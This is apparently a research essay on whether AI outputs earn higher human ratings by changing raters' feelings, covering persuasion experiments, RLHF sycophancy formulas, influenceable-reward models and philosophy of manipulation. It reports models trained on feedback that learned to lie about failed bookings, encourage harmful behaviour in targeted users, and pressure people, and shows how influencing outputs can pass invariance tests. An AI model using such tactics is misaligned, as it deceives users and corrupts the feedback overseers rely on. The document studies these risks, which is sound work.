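Large persuasion experiments raise a different doubt about whether an AI system needs emotional appeals at all. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change others' opinions on British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters who had prepared for the task and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point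 scale.

The researchers attribute this advantage to how much information the AI systems gave. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies as short and slow as a debater's, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Its conversations still lasted about as many turns, so its earlier success did not come from holding people's attention for longer.

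That experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. Another result fits the explanation less well. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by giving information, which their 2025 study had found to work best. The AI systems did not need emotional appeals to beat the debaters, but this comparison did not measure how much such appeals would have added. Giving people a lot of information also does not guarantee that they will judge it carefully. At 294 words per reply, a typical six-turn conversation contains more than 1,700 words from the AI system, and a reader can hardly check all of that during a chat, even if nobody tells them to hurry.

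Pressure on a person can also fail. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

### Ratings of the alarming message itself

None of these experiments compared people's scores for an urgent or alarming answer with their scores for a plain version that made the same claims. Most measured a decision or an opinion about something else, such as whether to buy a product or support a policy. Only two came close to measuring how people judged the AI system's own behaviour.

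The last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues looked for resentment. They asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app, showed them one of the farewell replies and asked what they would do next. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Would consider leaving the app | Would criticise it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Says only that that is all for now (control) | 46 | 35 |
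| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 43 | 36 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 48 | 39 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 60 | 52 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and need them | 70 | 62 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 74 | 67 |

The forceful replies that had kept people talking also made them want to leave the app and warn others about it. People thought a company deserved legal consequences more if its companion acted needy or grabbed the user than if it gave the control reply. But the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people talking longest, did not significantly raise any of these measures, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the control. They seem to have noticed the manipulation without holding it against the app.

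These are predictions by people who had not used the app, and real users might react differently. The control reply was also rather curt, and people's scores for wanting to leave after it were fairly high, which may have hidden a small increase from the milder tactics. Still, the results give some reason to expect crude pressure to lower a rating, even where it changes behaviour.

Sabour and colleagues asked participants after their conversations whether the agent had been helpful. For financial problems, 98% called the honest agent helpful, compared with 87% for the agent with a hidden aim and 79% for the one that also had a list of tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 87%, 86% and 76%. Manipulation did not make participants more likely to call an agent helpful, but it lowered the ratings only a little, considering how often the manipulative agents led people to a harmful choice.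 The agents used urgency and guilt in so few replies that these ratings mostly reflect their other methods.

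## Why training on human approval can favour such outputs

Sabour and colleagues told their manipulative agents which harmful option to promote, but training on ratings can make a model flatter or hurry people without such an instruction and without any aim of its own. A language model gives varied answers to the same question, so some of its answers to the bicycle-shop planner will happen to open with a compliment. If those answers get higher scores, training makes them more common, even if nobody at the company wanted compliments.

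Training also makes an output rarer if raters mark it down. The evidence that flattery raises ratings is mixed, and there is almost no direct evidence about urgency and alarm. A deadline might raise scores by making raters miss faults, but in the earlier example this effect helped only the flawed answer. If so, urgency would raise a model's scores in training mainly on questions it tends to get wrong.

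### From a biased label to a changed model

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how a preference in the labels becomes a tendency in the model's answers. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief, but their main result holds for any measurable feature of an answer, such as whether it contains a compliment or a deadline.

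If RLHF worked perfectly, the trained model would give answer y to prompt x with probability

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base is the starting model's probability, r is the reward model's score, and β, the inverse of the penalty strength λ used earlier, is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

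Let g be 1 for an answer that contains a compliment and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of g is the share of answers with compliments. After training, that share is E_base[g e^(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the starting share, E_base[g], leaves

change in share = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Compliments become more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with compliments have a higher average e^(βr) than answers without them.

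In an earlier example, a state shared by some raters added 0.12 to the fitted score of one type of answer, and training with β at 10 multiplied that type's odds by 3.3. Suppose the type is an answer with a compliment, and the starting model pays compliments in 20% of its answers. The new share is

(0.2 × 3.3) / (0.2 × 3.3 + 0.8) ≈ 45%

The bias in the labels was small, but the trained model gives more than twice as many compliments as before. The rise would be smaller with a smaller β. It also depends on how often the starting model gave compliments. If it did so in 1% of its answers, the share would rise only to about 3%, and if it never did, there would be none for training to favour.

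Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and perfect training, so real systems will not follow the formula exactly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Gao and colleagues, who found that optimising a model heavily for an imperfect reward model's scores can also worsen its true performance.

### A few successful compliments

The reward model can learn to favour compliments only from comparisons between an answer that contains one and an answer that doesn't. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability that raters choose the answer with the compliment, convert it to log-odds, and average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, answers with compliments get a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if raters usually prefer the answer with the compliment, because strong preferences against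 it in a few pairs can outweigh slight preferences for it in many others.

Suppose a model can give one plain answer or any of ten equally likely answers with praise. Nine of the ten beat the plain answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose praise in about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09

so answers with praise score slightly lower on average. Very light training therefore makes praise a little rarer. Stronger training all but eliminates the fawning answer and favours the other nine. If praise started in 20% of answers, it would appear in about 25% with β at 1 and 93% with β at 10.

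The experiments in which extra flattery brought no benefit or lowered ratings compared the average effects of flattering and ordinary systems. Training can still favour the particular compliments that raise ratings, even when flattery doesn't raise them on average.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing a feature. The change subtracts a fixed amount, 0.12 in the first example, from the score of every answer that has the feature. The developer needs a reliable way to detect the feature but doesn't need to know why raters liked it. When the feature is agreement with the user, the penalty applies only if the user's belief is false. It is harder to tell when a compliment is undeserved, so a similar penalty on praise would probably discourage some fair praise too.

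### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The covariance result assumes that the reward stays fixed while the model learns. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead allows the system's actions to change how a person evaluates those actions. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of a system that acts step by step. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the state, and the reward for each step.

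The Dynamic Reward MDP adds a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same action can earn different rewards from the same person in different states. The rule for what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

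In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The table gives his rating of each action.

| Bob's state when he rates | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and rates each step as it happens. Influencing him costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one. Over H steps, the totals are

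always influence: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

never influence: 10H

Influencing Bob produces higher ratings when H is at least 3, so a system that maximises these ratings will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at first.

When people rate an output after reading it, their initial objection may not count. Carroll and colleagues use the term "final reward" for an objective that scores everything by how the person judges it in the state they end up in. Under this objective, influencing Bob earns a higher reward even over a single step, because the influenced Bob awards 100 and the natural Bob would have awarded only 10 for doing nothing. They think RLHF for language models is close to this case, since raters compare answers after reading them, and they suggest that a model might learn to win comparisons by any means available, including flattery. In the notation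 used earlier, the rating that counts is V(o, S(o)), the person's verdict in the state the output produced.

Bob's conversion is a change of belief, but θ also includes emotions, so the same reasoning applies to a good mood that lasts only until the rater clicks. Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave open which parts of θ should count as a real change in what a person wants. They point out that existing methods for learning rewards don't separate passing emotions from the preferences they learn. Their model explains why a system could benefit from changing a rater's state, but it can't identify which part of the state changed in any real case.

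Judging outputs by what the person wanted beforehand does not always remove the incentive to alarm them. In another of their examples, which they admit is implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system that serves his original wish should therefore make him aim for three, which it does by making him anxious about dehydration. The original Charlie would score the outcome 0, his highest possible score, but the anxious Charlie scores it −5. Only the original Charlie's score counts, so the system gains by alarming him.

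Having the system consider only immediate ratings doesn't always help either. Clickbait can please people now and make them distrust the source later, and a system that ignores later ratings will never learn about the distrust. Labellers' scores for single answers have the same limitation, because they are given before any regret could affect them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One allows only actions that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction, which for Bob leaves only inaction. They also show that the numbers in Bob's case fit a personal trainer app that nags a tired woman into exercise she then welcomes. Since the mathematics is the same in both cases, it can't be used to determine which influence is acceptable.

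### Preference data and misled raters

In 2023, Sharma and others found early direct evidence that preference data rewards agreement by examining human choices in a dataset published by Anthropic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that selecting answers with a preference model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Shapira and colleagues add that people's preference for matching answers remained after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The data come from much older models, but people's choices may have changed less than the models have.

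The labels do not show why raters preferred agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour an answer that feels supportive or emotionally in tune with the user, even without sharing the user's mistaken belief. Or the rater may share that belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The first explanation need not involve the rater's own mood, since a rater can choose an answer because it would comfort someone else.

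Researchers have predicted more bias when people rate answers to their own prompts than when they rate answers to other people's, because a person who wrote a mistaken prompt probably believes the mistake. Comparing the two would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether raters favour an answer because they believe it or because they enjoy being told they were right, because the person who wrote the prompt is also the one most likely to enjoy hearing that.

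Their own experiments tested reward models, not people. For questions in which a user suggested or defended a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had an ordinary model produce several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This supports the claim that a biased reward can change a model's behaviour, but it can't show what raters felt when they produced the labels.

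In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used an answer key to compare how accurately people evaluated a model's answers before and after RLHF. They used ordinary training and did not instruct the model to deceive anyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, report that RLHF in that study led models to mislead people into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions.

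This is stronger evidence than a preference for agreement, because the approved answers can be shown to be wrong using an answer key. But a wrong answer can win approval by looking right, which changes the rater's beliefs without necessarily affecting their mood or making them feel hurried. An answer that is tiring to check could also reduce the rater's attention, so that they check it less carefully. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

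### Thumbs-up feedback

Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from users instead of paid labellers. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the latest model's conversations and trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up. Language models played the users. The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved acceptably in almost all test situations.

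| What the user wanted | What the model learned to do | Why the simulated user approved |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage it | The user wanted encouragement |
| A booking, which the software failed to make | Claim success, or discourage the trip | The user couldn't see the failure |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The user tried it and had a good experience |
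| Answers to political questions | Agree with extreme views | The user liked agreement |

In another version of the first setting, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it behaved properly with everyone else. After this training, it scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from travelling.

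Training on users' thumbs-up ratings could teach a model to tailor its flattery to each user, because a user's messages may reveal that they are lonely, proud or worried. A model normally has no information about the paid labeller who will judge its answer, so training on labellers' ratings can teach it only what works on average.

These users were simulated, so the experiments show that training can find and exploit approval of this kind if it exists, but not how often real people give it. The booking lies worked by hiding a fact from the user, not by affecting their mood. Encouragement in the therapy setting looks more like flattery, but a language model's prediction that someone would press thumbs-up does not measure what that person would feel.

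In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI said that year that a model's behaviour had declined because training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. This suggests that the problem can reach a widely used product. But people could prefer a flattering answer in the short term because they enjoy it, because they believe it, or both.

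### Ratings of disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real users' ratings. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Such distortion came mainly from sycophantic validation, such as confirming a user's belief that they were being stalked.

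Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that the user had acted against their own values or made judgments that did not reflect them.

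That contrast resembles the example of Bob. Someone who has accepted a false belief still holds it when judging the conversation, while someone who regrets a message the chatbot wrote for them has already seen the consequences. The pattern is good evidence that approval can be a poor guide to a user's interests, but much weaker evidence about the role of mood, because beliefs alone could explain it.

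Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less validating reply. People who seek validation may rate more generously whatever reply they get. The researchers classified signs of distress and other vulnerability, but these mostly reflect users' state or circumstances before the conversation. A thumbs-up from a distressed user doesn't show whether the chatbot's answer changed how they felt, or whether that change led to the rating.

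High ratings from users may not carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected replies by the preference model's score. Selecting from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The preference model therefore did not favour such replies as strongly as users' ratings suggested users did, but it did little to reduce them.

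### The same labels from different causes

None of these studies shows that an output won approval by changing a real rater's state. More data of the same kind would not show it either, because different causes can produce identical labels. Suppose a compliment improves the mood of one group of raters, who then choose the answer containing it 53% of the time. A second group, whose mood does not change, thinks the compliment would help the user and also chooses that answer 53% of the time. If the two groups make the same choices on every comparison, training on either group's labels produces the same reward model and the same trained model.

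A developer can therefore learn from preference data that raters prefer answers with compliments, and can penalise compliments, without learning whether the raters' mood influenced that preference. The cause still matters for predicting who will be affected. Raters who reward a compliment because it lifts their mood might stop when they judge answers written for someone else, whereas raters who think compliments help users might continue. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about the raters, collected as they read and judge.

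## When a change of state is a fair response to the output

Suppose someone tells an AI system that their kitchen smells of rotten eggs and asks what could have gone off in the fridge. The system correctly replies, "That sounds like a gas leak. Get everyone out now, don't touch any switches, and call the gas emergency line from outside." The reader feels alarmed, quickly goes outside, and rates the reply 9 out of 10 for usefulness. A plain version would give the same steps but present them as the usual advice for a suspected leak. Suppose a reader in the milder state that the plain version causes would rate the urgent reply 7.2. The effect through state is then 1.8 points, the same as for the bicycle-shop answer with the invented deadline.

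A developer who treated every effect through state as a fault would therefore train the system to sound relaxed about gas leaks. The size of the effect can't separate the two cases, so the difference must lie in the feeling and how the output produced it. Four conditions seem relevant:

- Fit: the feeling suits the facts.
- Relevance: the feeling bears on the question the rater has to answer.
- Endorsement: the rater, once calm and aware of how the output worked, would stand by the verdict.
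- Openness: the influence does not depend on being hidden.

Two more answers to the bicycle-shop planner show that an answer can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. In the first, the planner has costed three sites, and the system truthfully says that this was careful work. In the second, the system truthfully warns that the last two shops at the address closed within a year, but leaves out that the landlord would let the planner end the lease after six months.

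| Case | Fit | Relevance | Endorsement | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report of a gas leak | Yes | Yes, if the question is usefulness | Yes | Yes |
| False deadline | No | Only if the deadline were real | Probably not | No |
| Deserved praise | Yes | Not if the question is the quality of the advice | Probably | Yes |
| True facts chosen to frighten | Only with the facts included | Yes | Probably not | No |

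### Feelings that fit the facts

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object merits it. Olson's (2023) review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, a book by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, explains their view that a thing is fearsome if fear of it is warranted, whether or not anyone feels afraid. Carbon monoxide is fearsome even when the people in the room are relaxed because they can't smell it, while a harmless spider isn't fearsome even if it terrifies many people. The strength of the feeling matters too, since mild concern would not fit a gas leak and panic would not fit a small budget error.

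An emotion can be fitting even if a person ought not to feel it. As Yao recounts, D'Arms and Jacobson warned in 2000 against the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion misrepresents its object because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if nobody should laugh. It would be a similar mistake to judge whether a rating is good evidence by whether the AI's influence on the rater was acceptable. Suppose the person with the gas leak is reluctant to go outside, so the system claims that the kitchen will explode within a minute. The exaggeration may be justified because it could save a life. But the fear is stronger than the facts warrant, and a rating that depends on it is a poor measure of the answer's accuracy.

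The philosopher Robert Noggle based his 1996 account of manipulation on an idea close to fit. According to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. This last ideal explains what is wrong with the frightening selection of facts. The planner's fear fits everything the answer contains, but the answer directs their attention to the closures and away from the landlord's offer.

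Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on what the manipulator believes or on the actual facts. Claudia Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons they offer are bad, while Jason Hanna asks whether the influence really makes the person's thinking worse. Hanna's version is easier to apply to an AI system, because a tester can find out whether a deadline exists without deciding what the system knows. It still has to allow for risk. Alarm about a possible gas leak may be fitting even if the smell turns out to come from an old egg, since a serious chance of a leak also warrants fear.

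Manipulation can occur even when a person's feelings are appropriate. A companion app that keeps sending demands for an answer may reasonably irritate its user. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient takes a drug mainly to avoid upsetting the doctor. The patient may be right about the doctor's reaction and still be under improper pressure. Noggle (2025) tries to cover such cases by treating pressure as another way of inducing a mistake, in which people give in against their better judgment. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether pressure works that way.

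Fit is also hard to establish. Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson don't make clear how anyone can know which emotions are fitting. They defend anger partly by pointing to a deep and widespread human concern, but Olson replies that hostility to outsiders also seems deep and widespread. Pål-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that fit depends on what the particular person cares about. If so, having only five months of savings may warrant real fear in a planner with two children to support, but little in one who would happily return to their old job. A paid labeller often can't tell which kind of planner asked the question.

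### Feelings that bear on the question

A fitting feeling is a reason for a high score only if it bears on what the rater has to judge. Suppose a system correctly identified a gas leak and then told the reader to look for it with a lit match. The reader's fear would be fitting, but the answer would deserve a zero. Alarm that gets people out of the house is relevant when the rater is judging whether the answer was useful, but not when the rater is judging its spelling.

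This condition improves on the common idea that manipulation bypasses reason, which covers far too much if it counts any influence other than facts and arguments. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets may tell smokers nothing new, and someone who asks "How would you feel if they did that to you?" is appealing to feeling, yet neither seems manipulative. In both cases, the feeling concerns the matter the person is deciding. Moti Gorin's account of manipulation, as a process that deliberately fails to track reasons, allows for this.

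A change in the rater's state is a fair response to a moving poem, where the question is about the rater's feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that playing on an audience's emotions in a play does not seem wrong at all.

Whether a rater's reaction to deserved praise is relevant depends on what they are judging. The planner's pleasure at a true compliment doesn't show whether the system assessed the rent correctly, but it is relevant to whether the reply encouraged them, which may be part of what they wanted. A dishonest answer can also cause a relevant reaction. Fear about the shop's prospects is directly relevant to whether to sign the lease, even when the answer caused that fear by leaving out important facts.

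### The verdict of a calm and informed rater

The hypothetical verdict V(o, S(o′)) is the rating that raters would give the output o in the state caused by its plain version o′. Endorsement also requires that raters learn what the output did to them. The usual argument for this condition is that if people govern themselves by reflecting on what moves them, an influence they would reject on reflection interferes with their autonomy.

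A recent experiment comes close to testing endorsement directly. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent on a topic such as managing money. The agent had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view, using tactics such as flattery and claims of scarcity. About half the participants saw warnings about these tactics during the conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the advice, learned about the manipulation and the agent's hidden aim, and rated the advice again. The ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell further among those who had received no warnings, many of whom were learning about the manipulation for the first time.

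People in this study often changed their first verdicts, but the reason is unclear. The researchers revealed the tactics and the harmful aim together, and even a calm person would think less of an adviser with such an aim. Learning that a chatbot had tried to manipulate them may also have annoyed people, so they were better informed the second time but not necessarily calmer.

People can also be too quick to endorse what influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She may later be grateful, but it still seems the friend should have found another way if one was available. Similarly, a planner who signs a good lease because of a false deadline might happily confirm the 6.8 they gave the urgent answer, but they would be endorsing the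 outcome rather than the answer.

Sarah Buss criticises the argument from autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. Her critics reply that false information does reduce people's ability to achieve their own ends. But her point about courtship fits the endorsement condition quite well. A rater who knows that a compliment was meant to please them, and calmly decides that it belonged in a good answer, has endorsed its influence.

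### Calm people also misjudge

Using endorsement to decide whether a change of state was fair assumes that the calm verdict is the right one. The economist George Loewenstein gives a reason to doubt this, which he calls the hot–cold empathy gap. He argues that people in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how differently they would choose in a "hot" state such as fear, pain, hunger or craving, and that people in a hot state underestimate how much their wishes will change once it passes.

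Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. About a month before the birth, they generally preferred to avoid it. During active labour their preferences shifted towards having it, and a month after the birth they shifted back. The agreement between the two calm answers doesn't show that they were right. The women knew most about the pain while they were feeling it, and may have remembered it imperfectly a month later.

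The gap could affect paid labellers, who are usually calm when they judge answers to people who aren't. A labeller comparing replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation may underestimate how much a warm reply would help. Asking the user to rate the replies after calming down might not solve this, since the user may also forget how much the warmth mattered. These are predictions, because the childbirth study did not involve written advice.

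Some philosophers go further and argue that emotions can detect what matters better than calm judgment does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion gives the example of someone who concludes that they should become a professional musician, but whose stage fright is so bad that they go to law school instead. They later realise that law suits them better. Ronald de Sousa argues that emotions also help by narrowing our attention, because nobody has time to consider everything that might be relevant. Fear of a bear makes a person attend only to what will help them escape. Similarly, a completely calm reader of the gas warning might stay in the kitchen to deal with something less important.

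Antonio Damasio offered evidence from neurology for a similar view. He argued that patients with damage to a frontal brain region important for emotion struggled even with trivial choices, such as the date of their next medical appointment. Researchers still dispute whether the evidence supports his theory.

However, an emotion can direct attention away from the truth as easily as towards it. People in love may overlook plain evidence of deception. In *Emotion and Rationality*, a review of experiments, Pham reports that judgments based on feelings about the thing itself are quick and consistent, but short-sighted and insensitive to scale. The planner might therefore dread ruin about as much with ten months of savings as with five. In other experiments in the review, anxious people often chose an option before considering all the alternatives.

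Pham also found that strong arousal makes people rely more on the most informative cues and less on the others. That should help in a gas leak, where the smell is nearly the only cue that matters, but it could harm someone choosing a lease with a dozen important terms. Pham concludes that any general statement about whether emotion is rational would be misleading. Kauppinen (2022) writes in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* that philosophers agree that emotions influence moral judgment but disagree about whether to welcome that influence.

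Neither state is always more reliable, and formal models like those of Carroll and colleagues can't determine which should count, so the choice has to depend on the task. A calm rater is probably better at judging whether the figures for a lease add up, while someone in mourning may be better at judging whether a letter of condolence is comforting. There is no need to choose when raters in both states would agree, as the frightened and calm readers of the gas warning presumably would.

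### Influence that survives disclosure

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On their view, the deepest harm is to autonomy, because people can't reflect on an influence they don't notice.

People fail to notice many influences that seem harmless. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and a surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it, just as passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another but still may not shove someone off for their own gain.

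Alan Strudler suggests a more precise condition, that the influence works only because the person is unaware of it. One can test for this by imagining the output with its purpose or omissions disclosed. If the gas warning added "I'm being blunt so that you leave at once", the reader would still leave. If the true compliment added "I'm mentioning this to encourage you", it would lose little of its effect. But the urgent answer would lose most of its effect if it added "nothing actually requires you to decide tonight", as would the frightening one if it mentioned the landlord's offer.

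In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, warnings told people about this kind of influence while it was happening. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the view the agent was promoting, while people who saw warnings moved 3.3 points. Much of the agent's influence therefore depended on people not knowing what it was doing. But the warnings revealed a hidden motive along with each tactic, so the result doesn't show how much an emotional tactic would influence people if it were disclosed and had no bad motive behind it.

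Judging influence by its openness would also permit some of the crudest methods. Nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail can work even though they are obvious to their targets. The same was true of the pretended arm-grab in De Freitas and colleagues' study and the transparent flattery that Du and colleagues describe. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention behind it. This is a counterexample to some philosophers' reply that the manipulator hides an intention even when the influence is open.

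Defining manipulation by hidden intentions would be particularly awkward for AI systems, which may learn to flatter from ratings without intending anything. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences a person without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to them. Training on approval resembles this, since it can reward a compliment whether or not the planner deserved it.

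### When nobody can check the facts

A reader who has gone outside after a gas leak warning doesn't yet know whether the leak is real, but an engineer with a detector can find out that afternoon. Someone planning to open a shop may need years to learn whether it would fail, and even then the cause could be bad luck. People may never agree on whether someone will regret not forgiving a friend. Nobody can apply the fit condition in such cases, because judging whether fear suits the facts requires knowing them.

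The other conditions still apply, but they provide only indirect evidence of whether a reaction is warranted. Relevance depends mainly on the question, so a tester can establish that fear of failure is relevant to signing a lease without learning whether the fear is warranted. Testing for openness can show that an alarming sentence loses its effect once people know its purpose, but not whether the danger exists. A true warning may also lose force if readers resent being pushed.

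Even identifying the tactics is hard. Two of the researchers in the study by Smith and colleagues independently labelled 100 of the agent's replies and agreed only moderately about what was manipulative. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.35 and 0.49. An AI classifier scored no higher than 0.11 against their labels. The warnings worked in the experiment because the software could read the agent's plan for each reply, which an ordinary user or outside tester normally can't.

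Calm endorsement is weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose half of an AI system's alarming answers on some topic exaggerate the danger. Calm raters who know how the wording works, but can't check the danger, stand by their scores for 90% of the accurate answers and 60% of the exaggerated ones. If a score survives, the chance that the answer was accurate rises from 50% to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

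If the raters withdraw the score, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. In this example, withdrawn support is stronger evidence about an answer than continued support. Adding more raters would not reveal whether the danger was real, because they all lack the same fact.

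## Whether varying the rater's state from outside can detect the influence

Suppose a developer wants to know whether hurry affects the score of the urgent bicycle-shop answer. The developer could randomly divide raters into two groups, give one group plenty of time and the other a countdown clock, and ask everyone to read and score the same answer. This is an invariance test, because the answer should get the same score whether or not the rater is hurried. If the hurried group scores it higher, hurry affects how raters score this answer. If the groups agree, the developer may conclude that hurry played no part in the score.

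Agreement between the two groups doesn't justify that conclusion. An answer that hurries every reader can put both groups in the same state, and they may then agree because it influenced them all.

*It's Up to Interpretation*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a test of this kind with language models as the annotators. It reports that different affective states led to different preferences, but aggregating the choices hid these differences. Standard measures of agreement between annotators could not distinguish the patterned differences from random noise.

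Language models are convenient raters for these experiments because each can judge the same pair of outputs in many states. But a model told to act anxious may reproduce what people have written about anxious readers, which could differ from how anxious readers judge. The instruction would also stay in the model's input while it read the output, whereas a person who starts calm can become alarmed after one sentence. Researchers may therefore learn little from testing models about whether an output can replace the state a person started in.

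### How a strong output can pass

The test puts two groups of raters in different states before they read the output, then compares their average scores. But reading the output also changes the raters' state, and a strong enough output replaces most of that initial state. Both groups then judge the output in nearly the same state and give it about the same average score, so it passes the test even though it influenced them.

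A simple model shows how large the problem can be. Let 0 stand for calm and 1 for full hurry, and let e be the state in which the tester puts a rater before reading. The urgent answer pulls its readers towards 1. If w is the share of the final state that the answer determines, the rater's state when judging is

s = (1 − w) × e + w × 1

Suppose the average score is 5 + 2s, so that fully calm raters give the answer 5 and fully hurried raters give it 7. Raters who start calm have e = 0, which makes their final state w and their score 5 + 2w. Raters who start hurried have e = 1, so they stay at 1 and give 7 whatever the value of w. This leads to two quantities:

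gap between the groups = 7 − (5 + 2w) = 2(1 − w)

distortion in the calm group = (5 + 2w) − 5 = 2w

The distortion is the effect through state from the earlier examples, measured in raters who were calm before they read.

| Share of the state set by the answer (w) | Score from raters who started calm | Score from raters who started hurried | Gap | Distortion in the calm group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
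| 0.1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The gap and the distortion always add up to 2, so the gap is smallest when the distortion is greatest. An answer that adds 1.8 points to its score by hurrying its readers has a gap of only 0.2 and almost passes the test, while one that barely hurries them has a gap of 1.8 and fails. A plain version that caused no hurry would have the largest possible gap, 2, if hurry raised its score in the same way.

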